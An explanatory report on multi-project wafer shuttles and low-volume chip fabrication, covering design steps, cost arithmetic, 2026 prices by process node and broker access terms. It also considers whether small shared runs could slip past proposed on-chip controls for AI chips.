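# Multi-project wafer shuttles and low-volume chip fabrication for small designers

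## Custom chips, shared wafers and controls built into chips

A multi-project wafer (MPW) run, also called a shuttle, is a fabrication run in which several customers' chip designs share one set of masks and one batch of silicon wafers. CMP, a French non-profit service that organises such runs from Grenoble, dates from 1981, according to lecture slides by Baas at the University of California, Davis. For most of the time since, the customers were universities, research institutes and companies, but private individuals joined them in the 2020s. wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 2* lists universities, start-ups, hobbyists and established engineers among the buyers of the company's first run, which closed in November 2025.

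Over the same years, researchers and legislators began to discuss controls built into AI chips, such as a circuit that stops the chip from working without a valid licence. A law or treaty could require such controls, but it would achieve little if people could easily have equally useful chips made without them. So it matters how much a person or a small firm can get from a shared run.

### From circuit description to working chip

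*Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at the Technical University of Denmark in which twenty students designed a chip together in spring 2026. The chip measures 10 mm² and holds several small processors, 11 memory blocks and an accelerator that draws images by tracing rays of light.

A design like this starts as text in a hardware description language. The designer specifies which values the chip stores and how its logic changes them at each clock tick. Engineers call this level of description register-transfer level (RTL). Software simulates the RTL to look for faults, and a team may also load it onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, to catch faults that simulation missed.

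The next step is the layout. One program translates the RTL into logic gates, and others place the gates on the silicon, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive in time. All of these programs need the process design kit (PDK), a set of files with the foundry's rules, device models and building blocks for one of its processes. A foundry is a company or institute that manufactures other people's designs. Many foundries release a PDK only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The Danish students used an open PDK, which anyone may download without signing an agreement, for the 130 nm process of the American foundry SkyWater.

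The "130 nm" is the node, the name of a manufacturing generation. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) explains that it refers roughly to the smallest feature the process can make. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits. Nodes of 28 nm or older count as mature, but they are still useful. The same paper notes that Arduino boards, the small controllers popular with hobbyists, still carry chips from a 350 nm process.

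The layout must pass two checks before it goes to the foundry. The design-rule check looks for shapes the foundry can't print, such as two wires that are too close together. The layout-versus-schematic check works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the circuit the designer intended. A layout can pass both and still produce a bad chip, because neither check tests whether the intended circuit is sensible. Handing the finished layout to the foundry is called tapeout. In May 2026, the Danish class sent its files to ChipFoundry, which sells places on shared runs. The place cost about €15,000.

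The foundry's first physical product is the mask set, the patterned plates that print the design on the wafer. Each layer needs one or more plates. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* likens them to stencils. Light passes through a plate onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching or depositing material then turns the pattern into part of the circuit. This process repeats for each layer.

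A saw then cuts the wafer into individual rectangular chips called dies. A die without a package is called a bare die. An assembly house can seal the die in a plastic or ceramic package with metal contacts, or bond it directly to a circuit board. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. Customers often have to do the testing themselves. According to Europractice's *Activity Report*, prototypes ordered through this European service arrive unpackaged and untested unless the customer pays for more. Pezzarossa and colleagues test power, clock and reset before running software on the chip.

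This process takes months even when nothing goes wrong. Baas gives CMP's nominal time from the closing of a run to packaged chips as 11 weeks for ordinary processes and 16 to 24 weeks for advanced ones. Runs can take longer in practice. wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 1* lists a design deadline of 3 December 2025 for the company's first run. In *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*, the company's founder, Ansell (2026), reported the wafers' arrival on 28 May 2026, about 25 weeks later, and put the time at the foundry at 12 weeks.

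### Why the first chip costs so much

A customer pays for masks and setup once. Wafers, packages and tests cost money again for every batch. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on designing specialised chips, writes the relation as

unit cost = recurring cost per chip + one-time cost ÷ number of chips.

When the number of chips is small, the second term is much larger than the first. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a chip with a language model fixed permanently into its circuits, gives figures for 28 nm. The mask set costs $2–3 million. A finished wafer costs $4,500 and yields 69 to 86 working dies of the large size the smaller model needs. With packaging and testing, each chip costs at least $64 before any share of the mask cost. The table uses $2.5 million as the one-time cost, and its first row extends the paper's arithmetic to a quantity a small designer might want.

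| Chips made | One-time cost per chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $25,000 | about $25,060 |
| 10,000 | $250 | $314 |
| 100,000 | $25 | $89 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.50 | $66 |

Masks cost more relative to wafers at newer nodes. For 65 nm, *Flexible Phased Array Sheets* (2023) assumes $500,000 for the masks and $2,000 for a wafer, so the masks cost as much as 250 wafers. At 28 nm, they cost as much as 440 to 670 wafers, based on the figures above. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a mask set at more than $10 million for 7 nm and nearly $40 million for 3 nm.

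A small customer also has little use for a whole wafer. A research group testing whether its circuit works needs perhaps twenty dies, but a 200 mm wafer holds about 3,000 dies the size of the Danish students' chip. That estimate uses the formula in *Flexible Phased Array Sheets*, which allows for the partial dies lost at the wafer's round edge.

A shared run lowers the fixed cost for each customer by putting many customers' designs on the same masks and splitting the cost of the run among them. Europractice says the price can fall to 5–10% of the price of a single-customer run, and TSMC, the largest foundry, advertises savings of up to 90% on prototyping.

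Sharing a wafer reduces the cost of manufacture but not engineers' wages. A worked example in University of Cambridge lecture notes, using old figures for a 45 nm chip, lists $3 million for masks and $5.25 million for the wages of hardware and software engineers.

Most small customers go through a broker, an organisation that buys space on foundry runs and resells it with support. Brokers and foundries usually charge for a minimum area, however small the design. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) mentions services that charge for at least 2 mm by 2 mm at 16 nm and below, which costs close to $100,000.

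Customers who need more than a shared run provides can pay more for a run of their own. A multi-level mask (MLM) run serves a single customer and prints several layers from one mask plate. Europractice puts four layers on each plate, which cuts the number of plates to a quarter, and gives the customer a few wafers and a few hundred prototypes. An engineering run is a first run with a full mask set for one customer. *Foundry Services*, which outlines what the German institute Fraunhofer IIS offers as a broker, lists about six wafers for an engineering run, up to 50 samples for an ordinary shared run, and lots of 25 wafers for production.

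### What an on-chip control is

An on-chip control, also called a governance feature, is a function built into a chip that limits, locates or verifies its use on behalf of its maker or an authority. The literature often uses a broader term. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts network equipment and firmware updates as "hardware-enabled mechanisms". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms, several of which, such as cloud billing records, involve no change to a chip. Three proposals do concern the chip itself.

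The simplest control built into a chip is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared this method with others, including satellite positioning and video inspection. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, says in an interview that only signal timing and physical inspection met all their criteria (Tavenner, 2026, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

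A usage limit gives each chip a fixed allowance of arithmetic operations. A counter in the hardware or firmware tracks them, and the chip stops or slows sharply once it has used up the allowance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines this with signed permission to run. An authority issues a digitally signed licence, the chip checks the signature against a key stored inside it, and the chip will not work without a valid licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that expire after a set amount of computation, so that the owner has to keep getting new ones.

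The extra circuitry can be small. Ansari cites a design in which each security block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip with 80 billion transistors. It is harder to make the circuit resist an owner who wants to defeat it, and to get it into enough chips. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and repeats an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that such chips would take another four years to become widespread.

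A chip has these functions only if someone builds them in. For data-centre AI chips, a government knows which companies to ask. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few companies dominate the supply chain, with Nvidia designing most of the chips and TSMC making them, and Ansari warns that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls feasible is getting shorter. A shared run, by contrast, has dozens of designers, and the routine checks on their layouts test whether the foundry can print a circuit and would not detect a missing licence check.

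Existing proposals in the United States would not cover small designers. Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips for data centres. It leaves out chips not meant for data centres and chips that stay in the United States, cannot be read to require kill switches, and places no duty on a manufacturer that did not also design the chip. In the interview that Tavenner published at the end of October 2026, Feldgoise still called the related Chip Security Act "proposed". A stricter law or a treaty might reach further. Whether small runs would undermine it is open to argument, though measurements can mostly establish how much such runs can deliver.

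### Five measurements and four kinds of actor

"Useful" is too broad a test because it includes chips that run washing machines, which nobody proposes to license. Answering the question requires knowing which node a designer can get, how many chips, at what total cost, after how long, and with how much computing power. The cost has to include design work and packaging as well as the place on the run, and the time has to include a second attempt if the first chip fails.

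Existing rules provide some reference points for computing power. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes extra risk in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US order, since revoked, called for reports on computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that rate would reach the European threshold in a little over a day. If a home-designed chip performed a trillion operations a second, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take a hundred million of them to match that cluster. The computing power a fabrication run yields therefore depends on the number of chips multiplied by the power of each.

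The answers also depend on the designer. A hobbyist works alone, spends at most a few thousand dollars of their own money, uses free software and has nobody to negotiate with a foundry for them. Hobbyists are no longer a tiny group. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026) counts more than 2,000 designs made since 2022 through Tiny Tapeout, a project that fits hundreds of small designs onto a single chip, though many of those designs came from students and other learners.

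A university group has skilled labour and access to academic discounts, but must work within fixed teaching dates and a modest budget. Europractice's users, mostly universities and research institutes, submitted 753 designs in 2025. According to the NSF workshop report, even well-established American programmes rely on industry connections to pay for the chips students design in class.

A start-up or small firm has to sell something, so it needs hundreds or thousands of working chips and a way to order more. Circuit Digest's *Custom Silicon at 7 Dollars* describes how a firm might use a batch of 1,000 from wafer.space, with the first hundred going into a prototype that fails, the second hundred into one that works, and about 500 left for the first customers.

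A well-funded organisation, whether a large company, a state agency or a rich private group, can pay millions for its own mask set and order wafers by the lot. It may still use a shared run to test a circuit cheaply before committing to volume. For a run of its own, the constraint is whether a foundry will accept the order.

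## How a shared run divides its costs, and 2026 prices by node

A shared run is cheap partly because it starts on a fixed date. The foundry makes the designs it has by then, and a team that isn't ready waits for the next run. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists the dates for shared runs at TSMC from 130 nm down to 7 nm.

### From reservation to bare dies

For the 28 nm run of June 2026, customers had to reserve a place by 25 February and sign an order by 3 April. Europractice describes several of TSMC's runs as "extremely loaded" and starts a waiting list when necessary. Customers can't reserve a second place as a backup.

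The next deadline, on 6 May, was for a dry-run layout, a trial version that lets the broker find errors in time to correct them. The final layout was due on 31 May, and tapeout followed on 2 June. Muse Semiconductor, an American broker that deals only with TSMC, allows customers to submit the trial layout as late as 14 days before tapeout and the final one 7 days before. In 2018, Muse offered a $200 gift card to customers who delivered both layouts on time at 65 nm or below, according to a handout among Baas's course materials.

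Many designs include licensed blocks, such as memories. TSMC's staff insert the vendor's layout of each block at the end, so Europractice wants these designs two weeks earlier. If there is a typo or a missing file, the designer has to resubmit the design for merging.

After tapeout, the foundry arranges all the designs side by side in one rectangle, the exposure field, which is the area the printing machine can expose at one time (up to 26 mm by 33 mm on modern equipment). Each TSMC customer has already put a protective frame, the seal ring, around its design and left an 80-micrometre strip for the saw. The foundry makes the masks, and the machine prints the same rectangle repeatedly across the wafer, so every complete field contains one copy of each customer's design.

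The number of dies therefore depends on wafer size. Muse delivers 100 dies from a 300 mm wafer and 40 from a 200 mm wafer, close to the ratio of the wafers' areas. Europractice's customers get 50 dies from the German foundry X-FAB and 40 from IHP, a German research institute with its own chip factory. USJC, a Japanese foundry, supplies 60 per wafer. Muse will also ship a whole wafer, but it first removes the other customers' designs, which leaves the wafer fit only for electrical probing.

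The table shows how long the process took at different nodes in TSMC's 2026 calendar. The dates are for the June runs, except at 7 nm, where they are for the first run, in April.

| Node | Reserve by | Final layout | Tapeout | Estimated shipment | Days from tapeout to shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 25 February | 31 May | 2 June | 3 August | 62 |
| 65 nm | 25 February | 14 June | 16 June | 28 August | 73 |
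| 28 nm | 25 February | 31 May | 2 June | 23 August | 82 |
| 16 nm | 25 February | 28 May | 1 June | 28 August | 88 |
| 7 nm | 23 December 2025 | 5 April | 7 April | 6 August | 121 |

A customer waits about six months from reservation to shipment at nodes from 65 nm to 16 nm, and more than seven months at 7 nm. These estimates are for orders of fewer than 200 dies and exclude packaging. Europractice warns that a run may need another one to three weeks. Baas gives one to two weeks for data preparation at CMP, the French broker, and two to three weeks for dicing and packaging.

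A designer may also have to wait before making a reservation. Anyone who wants the full layouts of TSMC's standard logic cells has to apply for them, and Europractice says TSMC's review can take up to three months.

A second attempt roughly doubles the time. A team that received its 28 nm chips on 23 August and found a fault had eight days to reserve a place on the December run, the last of the year. The corrected chips would arrive around 28 February 2027, a year after the first reservation. At 130 nm and 90 nm, TSMC's calendar has only one run in 2026, so a team that misses the deadline has to wait until at least 2027.

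### How the bill is calculated

TSMC explained the basic rule when it introduced its shared runs. TSMC (1998) divided the shared area into basic blocks and charged each customer in proportion to the number it used. Most sellers now quote a rate per square millimetre, but the principle is the same. The organiser adds up the cost of the run and divides it by the area it expects to sell:

rate *p* = (masks + wafers + handling) ÷ area sold

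Each customer then pays

bill = *p* × the larger of the design's area and the minimum charged area.

IHP's prices for open-source designs at 130 nm follow the first formula. Europractice lists a rate of €1,500 per mm² if customers together take more than 100 mm², and €1,000 if they take more than 150 mm². At either threshold, the run brings in €150,000, which seems to be about what IHP needs to cover its costs. A fuller run therefore lowers the price for every customer.

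The same rough check works for other prices. The Swiss Paul Scherrer Institute's *TSMC 28nm overview* gives the cost of a full mask set as $150,000 at 110 nm (from the Taiwanese foundry UMC), $500,000 at 65 nm and $1.2 million at 28 nm. UMC's 110 nm rate on the 2026 list works out at €972 per mm², and TSMC's smallest 65 nm and 28 nm places cost €4,491 and €10,609 for 1 mm². At one dollar to the euro, the organiser would cover the cost of the masks by selling about 154 mm² at 110 nm, 111 mm² at 65 nm or 113 mm² at 28 nm, each less than a fifth of a full exposure field.

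The 28 nm figure depends heavily on the cost of the masks. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* put them at $2–3 million, which would raise the area to between 190 and 280 mm². Either way, a full field sold at these rates would bring in far more than the masks cost. The difference has to cover wafers, dicing, engineers' time, profit and any unsold space. Foundries and brokers don't publish the split.

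Organisers risk being left with empty space on a wafer, and they pass some of that risk on to customers. GlobalFoundries' *GlobalShuttle multi-project wafer program* fixes a run's tapeout month only once there is enough demand. Europractice warned customers in 2021 that low participation could change the dates or price of runs in gallium nitride, a material for power electronics, or cancel them. An organiser can also bring its own customers. NW AI Hub (2026), an American network of universities, companies and laboratories, filled its first 40 nm run at TSMC with sixteen projects.

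The second formula matters most to people with small designs. *Chipstitch*, a 2026 paper on cheaper prototypes by Kim, Yarzada and colleagues, describes a cryptography circuit that needs only 0.076 mm² at GlobalFoundries' 12 nm node. At the 2026 standard rate, that area would cost about €2,090. But GlobalFoundries charges for at least 4 mm², so the designer would pay €110,000, more than fifty times as much. According to the paper, such projects can go ahead only by joining a larger project on the same run.

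The final price can differ from the published rate. X-FAB rounds the area up to the next whole square millimetre and charges extra for optional process steps. In Europractice's example, these options raise the price of a 10 mm² chip at 180 nm from €13,140 to €16,900. Foundries also measure the billed area differently. TSMC shrinks 28 nm layouts slightly during manufacture and charges for the finished size, so each square millimetre billed covers about 1.23 mm² of the layout as drawn. GlobalFoundries charges for the size before any shrinking.

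### Selling a block in smaller pieces

TSMC's ordinary shared runs have a minimum area of 25 mm² at 130 nm, 12 mm² at 65 nm, 6 mm² at 28 nm and 4 mm² at 16 nm. A student's test circuit is often much smaller, so Europractice offers mini@sic. It buys a standard block from the foundry and resells it in smaller, cheaper pieces, according to its *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*.

A standard block on UMC's 180 nm process measures 5 mm by 5 mm and costs €16,750. Europractice divides it into nine squares, each 1.525 mm on a side, and sells them for €4,110 each. The gaps between the squares take up about a sixth of the block. A customer who buys one square pays about a quarter of the price of a full block, but the price per mm² rises from €670 to about €1,770. If Europractice pays the list price for the block, it recovers that amount when it sells the fifth square, even if the other four go unsold.

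GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process follows the same pattern. Mini@sic cuts the minimum area from 4 mm² to 1 mm² but raises the price per mm² from €27,500 to €36,300, so it is cheaper for designs of up to about 3 mm².

The small places have other disadvantages. The mini@sic edition of Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists 19 May as the final layout deadline for the June run at 28 nm. This was twelve days earlier than for an ordinary place, because Europractice had to assemble the block before passing it on. Both kinds of place shared the same foundry run and estimated shipping date. Mini@sic had five dates at 28 nm in 2026, compared with eight for ordinary places. Mini@sic customers also may not divide their piece further.

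Buyers of an ordinary block can put several designs in it. Europractice adds a €1,000 checking fee for UMC blocks with four or more independent designs. A department with four small circuits could therefore fill one 180 nm block for €17,750, or about €4,440 per circuit. That is slightly more than a mini@sic square costs, but each circuit gets more than twice the area.

Kim and colleagues want to go further by putting many circuits on a single die. Their software fits the circuits together and runs a narrow connection between them. They completed the layout of a 25-circuit chip for Intel's 16 nm process and tested it in simulation. Compared with giving each circuit its own standard chip frame, the method reduced costs by a factor of up to 9.9 at 130 nm and up to 14.5 at 16 nm, depending on the mix of circuits. If 100 circuits shared 1 mm² at $20,000, each would cost $200, enough for a small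 four-core processor, excluding the fee charged by whoever assembles the chip.

Only one circuit can run at a time, and data enters and leaves slowly, which matters to anyone hoping to use such chips rather than measure them. Kim and colleagues set out to make it cheap to prove that an idea works in silicon, and the design is enough for that, but it would be a poor way to build a working computer.

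### Prices in 2026

The table lists standard prices, without academic discounts. Euro prices come from Europractice's 2026 list, and dollar prices come from Kim and colleagues, who took the Muse prices from the company's website in April 2025. GSME, a chip design and manufacturing company, has since bought Muse (GSME, 2025). The mini@sic rate is for the first square millimetre, and additional area costs a little less.

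| Process | Price per mm² | Minimum charged area | Smallest bill | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm | €913 | 6 mm² | €5,478 | Firms and academia |
| GlobalFoundries 130 nm | €1,760 | 12 mm² | €21,120 | Firms and academia |
| GlobalFoundries 55 nm | €5,170 | 9 mm² | €46,530 | Firms and academia |
| GlobalFoundries 28 nm | €12,430 | 4 mm² | €49,720 | Firms and academia |
| GlobalFoundries 22 nm | €17,820 | 4 mm² | €71,280 | Firms and academia |
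| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | €27,500 | 4 mm² | €110,000 | Firms and academia |
| TSMC 65 nm, mini@sic | €4,491 | 1 mm² | €4,491 | Academia and spin-outs |
| TSMC 28 nm, mini@sic | €10,609 | 1 mm² | €10,609 | Academia and spin-outs |
| TSMC 16 nm, mini@sic | €30,592 | 1 mm² | €30,592 | Academia and spin-outs |
| TSMC 180 nm, Muse | $1,250 | 5 mm² | $6,250 | Firms and academia |
| TSMC 28 nm, Muse | $13,800 | 1 mm² | $13,800 | Firms and academia |
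| TSMC 16 nm, Muse | $23,000 | 1 mm² | $23,000 | Firms and academia |
| Intel 16 nm | $20,000 | 4 mm² | $80,000 | Universities |

The minimum area can affect the smallest bill more than the rate does. GlobalFoundries charges more than twice as much per square millimetre at 28 nm as at 55 nm, but its smallest bill is only 7% higher because the minimum area is smaller. The Europractice list prices STMicroelectronics' 28 nm process at €9,000 per mm² with a minimum of 1.25 mm², which would make the smallest bill €11,250, but the 2026 calendar has no date for that process.

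Ordinary companies cannot get some of the lowest prices. Europractice offers TSMC runs to universities, research institutes and their spin-outs (*Multi-Project-Wafer Prototyping*, 2026). Member universities can get special prices at 16 nm, and selected ones can use 7 nm if TSMC approves. GlobalFoundries restricts its mini@sic places to universities and research institutes. IHP's listed prices cover companies, but only for educational designs or publicly funded research.

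A firm without a university connection can still buy space on a shared run. GlobalFoundries accepts start-ups and new customers on its ordinary runs, and USJC offers fixed areas of about 4 mm by 4 mm at 55 nm and 40 nm to customers in Japan and abroad. Muse accepts commercial companies and, like mini@sic, combines several customers' designs to meet TSMC's minimum. Muse's prices are by far the lowest in the table for a firm that needs a newer node. It charges $23,000 to have a 1 mm² chip made at 16 nm, about a fifth of the minimum charge at GlobalFoundries' 12 nm node.

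Prices at 28 nm have changed little since 2018. Muse charged $14,000 per mm² that year, slightly more than in 2025. Europractice's *TSMC 28nm HPC CMOS Micro Block* (2019) listed 1 mm² at €9,600 for European academics, and the discounted 2026 price for a closely related process is €8,509. Muse's 180 nm rate, by contrast, rose from $1,000 to $1,250 per mm² between 2018 and 2025.

### Entry fees and the cost of a logic gate

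A 10 mm² design, the size of the Danish students' chip, is larger than both of GlobalFoundries' minimum areas, so the customer pays only for the area used. At 180 nm, the price is 10 × €913 = €9,130. At 12 nm, it is 10 × €27,500 = €275,000, about thirty times as much.

The two chips would hold different amounts of circuitry, though. Engineers often measure a circuit in gate equivalents, where one unit is the area of a two-input NAND, a simple logic gate. Kim and colleagues put the area of a large version of this gate at 11.26 µm² in SkyWater's 130 nm process and roughly 0.33 µm² in Intel's 16 nm process. The corresponding gate in GlobalFoundries' open 180 nm cell library (2022) takes up 35.12 µm².

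The next table combines these areas with the prices above. It uses SkyWater's figure for GlobalFoundries' 130 nm process and Intel's for the 12 nm process, so those rows are approximate. The calculation also assumes that gates fill the whole chip, leaving no room for memory, wiring gaps or contacts.

| Process | Area per gate | Cost per million gates | Gates in the minimum area | Smallest bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
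| GlobalFoundries 180 nm | 35.12 µm² | €32,100 | 171,000 | €5,478 |
| GlobalFoundries 130 nm | 11.26 µm² | €19,800 | 1.1 million | €21,120 |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 0.33 µm² | €9,100 | 12 million | €110,000 |
| Intel 16 nm | 0.33 µm² | $6,600 | 12 million | $80,000 |

From 180 nm to 12 nm, the minimum charge rises twentyfold, while the cost per gate falls by more than two-thirds. Only a large design benefits from the lower cost per gate. The 10 mm² chip at 180 nm has room for about 285,000 gates. At 12 nm, those gates would fit in less than 0.1 mm², but the customer would still pay for 4 mm², so the same circuit would cost €110,000 instead of €9,130.

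On these figures, 12 nm becomes cheaper at about 3.4 million gates. A 180 nm chip with that many gates would be about 120 mm², twelve times the area of the students' chip.

The advantage per gate may be smaller than the table suggests. GlobalFoundries' open library is for 5-volt circuits, which need large transistors. STMicroelectronics' *CB65000 Series* data sheet lists 85,000 gates per mm², including wiring space, for a 1.8-volt, 180 nm process. At €913 per mm², a million of those gates would cost about €10,700, only slightly more than at 12 nm, and the 180 nm chip would remain cheaper up to about 10 million gates. The data sheet may use a smaller gate as its unit than Kim and colleagues do, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates.

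All these fees include a batch of identical dies, but very little silicon in total. At Muse's 28 nm price, $13,800 buys 100 dies of 1 mm², or $138 per square millimetre. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* gives a figure of $4,500 for a finished 28 nm wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so each square millimetre costs about six cents, excluding the mask set, which the customer must also buy.

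## MOSIS, Europractice and the terms on which brokers admit customers

The brokers that sell places on shared runs also decide who may take part. The groups they admit have changed several times since the first services opened.

### MOSIS, from a defence project to a shop

The American broker MOSIS had a forerunner at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. According to the University of Michigan's *VLSI Timeline*, Lynn Conway and two colleagues closed a shared run on 4 December 1979 with 82 projects by 124 designers at 12 universities. The packaged chips went out 29 days later. A second run in 1980 carried 171 projects and took 37 to 47 days. Both runs were faster than any in TSMC's 2026 calendar, though they used far simpler processes.

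The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California held its own trial in August 1980, using software that dealt with customers automatically. The trial packed 65 projects from eight organisations into 18 dies, according to the institute's annual report for that year, quoted by the blog rdv live from Tokyo (2025). The eight included ISI itself, Stanford, Caltech and the National Bureau of Standards. After a period of debugging, the service opened in January 1981.

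DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded MOSIS. Its *MOSIS semiconductor service* gives the turnaround as four to ten weeks and describes the main benefit as sparing researchers the negotiations needed to get a chip made. ISI negotiated for them and resold the foundries' silicon on a non-profit basis, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school.

At first, the customers were mainly government researchers and universities. MOSIS 2.0's *The Legacy of MOSIS* reports 1,706 designs in the year to June 1985, when DARPA and the National Science Foundation began a joint programme for universities that taught chip design. In the autumn of 1987, DARPA asked ISI to set up a commercial service for outside customers, but it still expected most orders to come from government contractors and universities. ISI was working with 13 mask makers and seven foundries that year.

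MOSIS went on to handle more than 60,000 designs from over 50 government laboratories and agencies, 800 colleges and universities, and more than 100 companies. Lee's *The vision of MOSIS 2.0* puts the peak at around 3,000 orders and up to $10 million in sales a year. That is roughly $3,300 an order, close to today's price for Europractice's smallest 180 nm place, without adjusting for inflation.

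ISI relaunched the service as MOSIS 2.0 in 2023, again with defence money. It belongs to California DREAMS, one of eight regional hubs in the defence department's Microelectronics Commons programme, and puts new emphasis on compound semiconductors such as gallium nitride, which outperform silicon at high frequencies. Lee reports in *MOSIS 2.0’s First Year* that the service began accepting outside customers in summer 2024 and serves the defence department, universities and industry. An engineer guides each customer's project. The managers want $20 million in annual revenue and hope to do without subsidy by 2028.

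In July 2026, MOSIS 2.0 signed an agreement with GlobalFoundries. *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy* (James, 2026) reports that customers can start on a shared run and later move to production with their own mask set through the same broker. The agreement covers GlobalFoundries' FinFET processes, which use fin-shaped transistors and include its 12 nm node. A small firm with a working prototype no longer has to arrange separate access to the foundry for production, though it still has to pay for the masks.

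MOSIS 2.0 announced another expansion on 23 November 2026. California DREAMS is combining with the Northwest hub, and MOSIS 2.0's customers will also be able to use that hub's shared runs at TSMC.

### Europractice and its new neighbour

European universities in the late 1980s had neither modern design software nor an affordable way to make chips. Carl Das, who has chaired Europractice since 1995, recalls in its activity report that industry was warning of a shortage of trained engineers. The European Commission responded in 1989 with EUROCHIP, which gave 50 selected universities a lecturer's post, design software, places on shared runs and a way to test the results. Another 68 joined at their own expense, and by 1995 around 400 institutions were designing chips.

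Small companies wanted the same service. A separate consortium, ChipShop, already offered industry a similar one, and in 1995 its partners joined those of EUROCHIP to form Europractice. The new organisation preferred European foundries, but Das says that TSMC and its Taiwanese rival UMC both approached it, so they evidently saw some benefit in serving customers who ordered a few dozen dies at a time.

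Europractice's users submitted 753 designs in 2025 for fabrication at 14 foundries. TSMC received the most, followed by GlobalFoundries and IHP, whose open design kits are attracting more users. Institutions in the European Union sent 68% of the designs, including 175 from Germany, and the rest of Europe, the Middle East and Africa sent another 17%. Asia accounted for 9%, the Americas for 5% and Oceania for 1%.

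Most of these designs use old processes. The largest group, a third of users, chose nodes between 110 nm and 350 nm. Nodes from 28 nm to 22 nm came second, with 95 designs on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process and 39 on a version to which the French institute CEA-Leti adds a new type of memory. Another 172 prototypes used 65 nm and related nodes. If a third of users means about 250 designs, at least 550 of the 753 were at 22 nm or older, not counting those at 28 nm. Four universities used TSMC's 7 nm process for the first time.

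CORDIS's *Research, Entrepreneurship, Training, IP-exchange & Chip pLatform of EUROPRACTICE Services*, a progress report to the European Commission, counts 852 designs, including those from companies, in the year to September 2024. Small and medium-sized firms submitted 23.5% of them, or about 200, and everyone else submitted about 650. The 753 designs counted for 2025 all came from academic and research institutions, so academic use seems to have grown.

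In October 2025, Europractice began a three-year project with money from the Chips Joint Undertaking, the EU's semiconductor partnership. Under this project, it concentrates on universities and research institutes and has handed most of its work with start-ups and small firms to a new body, the EU Chips Design Platform (EuroCDP). Europractice's 2026 prices for ordinary GlobalFoundries runs still cover firms, however.

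EuroCDP has the same main backer, and the Belgian research institute imec leads it as well, according to EuroCDP's *Press kit*. Its first services were due in January 2026. Besides space on a wafer, the plan includes design software, licensed circuit blocks, packaging, testing, mentoring and financial help, according to the announcement on the German science news service idw. Romano Hoofman, presenting the platform in Bits&Chips (2025), said it would provide access to commercial foundries such as TSMC, GlobalFoundries and X-FAB as well as to publicly funded pilot lines.

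Europractice accepts academic and research institutions from anywhere in the world, and users in 43 countries submitted designs in 2025. EuroCDP is limited to organisations based in EU member states and the other countries that take part in the Chips Joint Undertaking. A start-up outside those countries has to try a commercial broker such as Muse or go to a foundry. A hobbyist without a company or a university post does not fit either programme's criteria.

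### What the customer has to show and sign

The kind of organisation a customer belongs to affects its access to design software and the price it pays, as well as its admission. Europractice negotiates low prices for professional design software, but the licences cover only education and non-commercial research. A university spin-out may use certain tools cheaply to make a proof-of-concept chip, but it pays an additional fee if it then wants to sell the design. EuroCDP tells firms to check their eligibility before using its tools, including those in its 2026 agreement with the software company Siemens.

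A confidentiality agreement usually comes next, because the process design kit contains details of the foundry's technology. The agreement requires the designer to protect the files and gives the foundry a named party to hold responsible. Open kits remove this step, but Europractice offers them for only a few processes, mainly at 130 nm and 180 nm.

US export rules list warning signs, known as red flags, for exporters to watch for. An exporter that notices one has to ask about the chips' end use, end user and country of destination. If the answers don't resolve the concern, it has to seek advice from the government or apply for a licence.

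The purchase order commits the customer to pay. When it arrives, the broker knows who the customer is, which process they want and how much area they will use, but not necessarily what the circuit does.

These agreements take time even when nobody objects to the customer. When the defence company Northrop Grumman wanted to test a new way of patterning chips at a University of Southern California laboratory, the legal agreements and setup would normally have taken months. Lee reports that the test took two weeks because both organisations belonged to the California DREAMS hub, which had already settled the terms.

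The Northwest AI Hub's planned 28 nm run at TSMC shows how strict the conditions can be. *CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle* (Wong and Omid-Zohoor, 2026), a March presentation to prospective users, sets out the terms. Participants must be American organisations and members of the hub. They must sign a membership agreement, a user agreement and a four-way confidentiality agreement with the hub, the wafer broker and TSMC. All the silicon must remain in the United States, including bare dies and wafer fragments.

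The hub also selects projects on merit, and plans to take 20 to 25. Its staff review each proposal for technical fit and readiness, then an executive committee gives final approval. Every project must add something to the finished TSMC wafer, such as a new type of memory, a sensor or a circuit that carries light. The hub gives priority to work relevant to AI hardware, national security, innovation or commercial use.

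In return, the hub pays for the whole mask set, which costs more than $1.1 million, a subsidy of $44,000 to $55,000 per project. Users pay only for the wafers they request and any later processing, packaging and engineering help.

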